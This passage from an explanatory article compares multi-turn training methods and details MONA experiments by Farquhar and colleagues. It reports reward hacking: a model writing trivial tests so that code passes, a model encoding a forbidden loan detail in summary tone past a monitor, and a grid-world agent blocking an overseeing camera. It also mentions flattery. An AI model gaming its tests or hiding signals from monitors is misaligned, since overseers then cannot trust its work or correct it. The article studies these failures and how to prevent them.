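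In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, so that almost any code would pass. MONA used the same rewards but kept the reward for passing from influencing how the model wrote the tests. The measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

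In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications, leaving out a personal detail it was supposed to ignore, and then made decisions from the summaries. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the detail through the summary's tone, and a monitor that looked for mentions of the detail didn't catch this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on the detail.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's forecast with an observed result, letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and rewarding the summary based on the outcome. The hidden signals came back because the fixed copy also responded to tone. This is a problem for most of the methods above, since they reward a reply according to what happened after it. Even Iterative PPO, which optimises one reply at a time as MONA does, takes its values from observed outcomes, so it lacks MONA's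 protection.

Supporters of later feedback can reply that overseers' forecasts may be wrong, like those of a rater who thinks users hate questions, and that MONA never uses outcomes to correct them. MONA also doesn't prevent flattery, which can earn a high rating in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the flattery problem and discuss RLHS as a proposed remedy. But for very capable future systems, they think it is safer to rely on forecasts and improve the overseer's ability to judge each step.

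Their third experiment suggests an intermediate horizon as a compromise. In a simple grid world, an agent gets a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera is supposed to end the task after one box. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With a very short horizon and poor forecasts, it often failed to do the task at all. Some intermediate horizons were long enough to make up for the poor forecasts but too short for the trick to increase the agent's reward. Finding such a horizon for a chatbot would be much harder, because the developer wouldn't know in advance how many steps a trick takes.

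A model trained with MONA also misses good plans that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained with MONA could hardly have learned it. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead of MONA, because those systems could do only limited harm.

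Their experiments show that training with longer horizons can produce such tricks, but the researchers built each task to contain one. The evidence from conversations is weaker, since longer horizons didn't make harmful behaviour more common in Williams and colleagues' study of user manipulation. A developer choosing between the approaches has to weigh the demonstrated harm of poor foresight against a risk that probably grows as models get better at planning.

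### What the longer rewards still leave out

The methods differ in whose reactions they use and in how far they follow a conversation.

| Method | Who plays the user | What supplies the reward or label | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIC (Li and colleagues) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Deliberately worse replies | Up to five added turns |
| MTPO (Shani and colleagues) | A small language model | An LLM's choice between conversations, or the sale price | End of the conversation |
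| REFUEL (Gao and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-70B | An existing reward model | At most five turns |
| Iterative PPO (Jiang and colleagues) | Real customers | A recorded result, such as a sale | End of the conversation |
| CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | Task success, length and an LLM judge | One to three turns ahead |
| Turn-wise credit (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-14B | Task success and length | End of the conversation |
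| MONA (Farquhar and colleagues) | Nobody, in the experiments | The overseer's forecast | As far as the overseer can foresee |

A longer horizon can worsen the errors in a simulated user's behaviour. The simulated users in CollabLLM cooperate towards a fixed goal, whereas a person may lose patience, change their mind or leave. A policy trained only with patient users will learn that asking questions has little downside. Each further turn also adds another simulated reaction, and the PRISM-X comparison found that simulated users became less like real ones as conversations went on.

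Recorded outcomes avoid this problem but are scarce. If 2% of sales conversations end in a purchase, 1,000 of them contain about 20 successes, and every message before a success gets some of the credit. Dividing the credit better helps only if there are enough successes to learn from. A developer can get a denser signal from an LLM judge, but this means relying on an immediate judgment again.

Apart from MONA's, every reward in the table stops at the end of the conversation or earlier. These rewards leave out the student's exam and the user's health a month later, however many turns the training covers. The formula for G could include an exam score from three weeks later if somebody collected it. But the credit for that score would then have to be divided among all the replies the student received in those weeks, as well as classes, textbooks and sleep.
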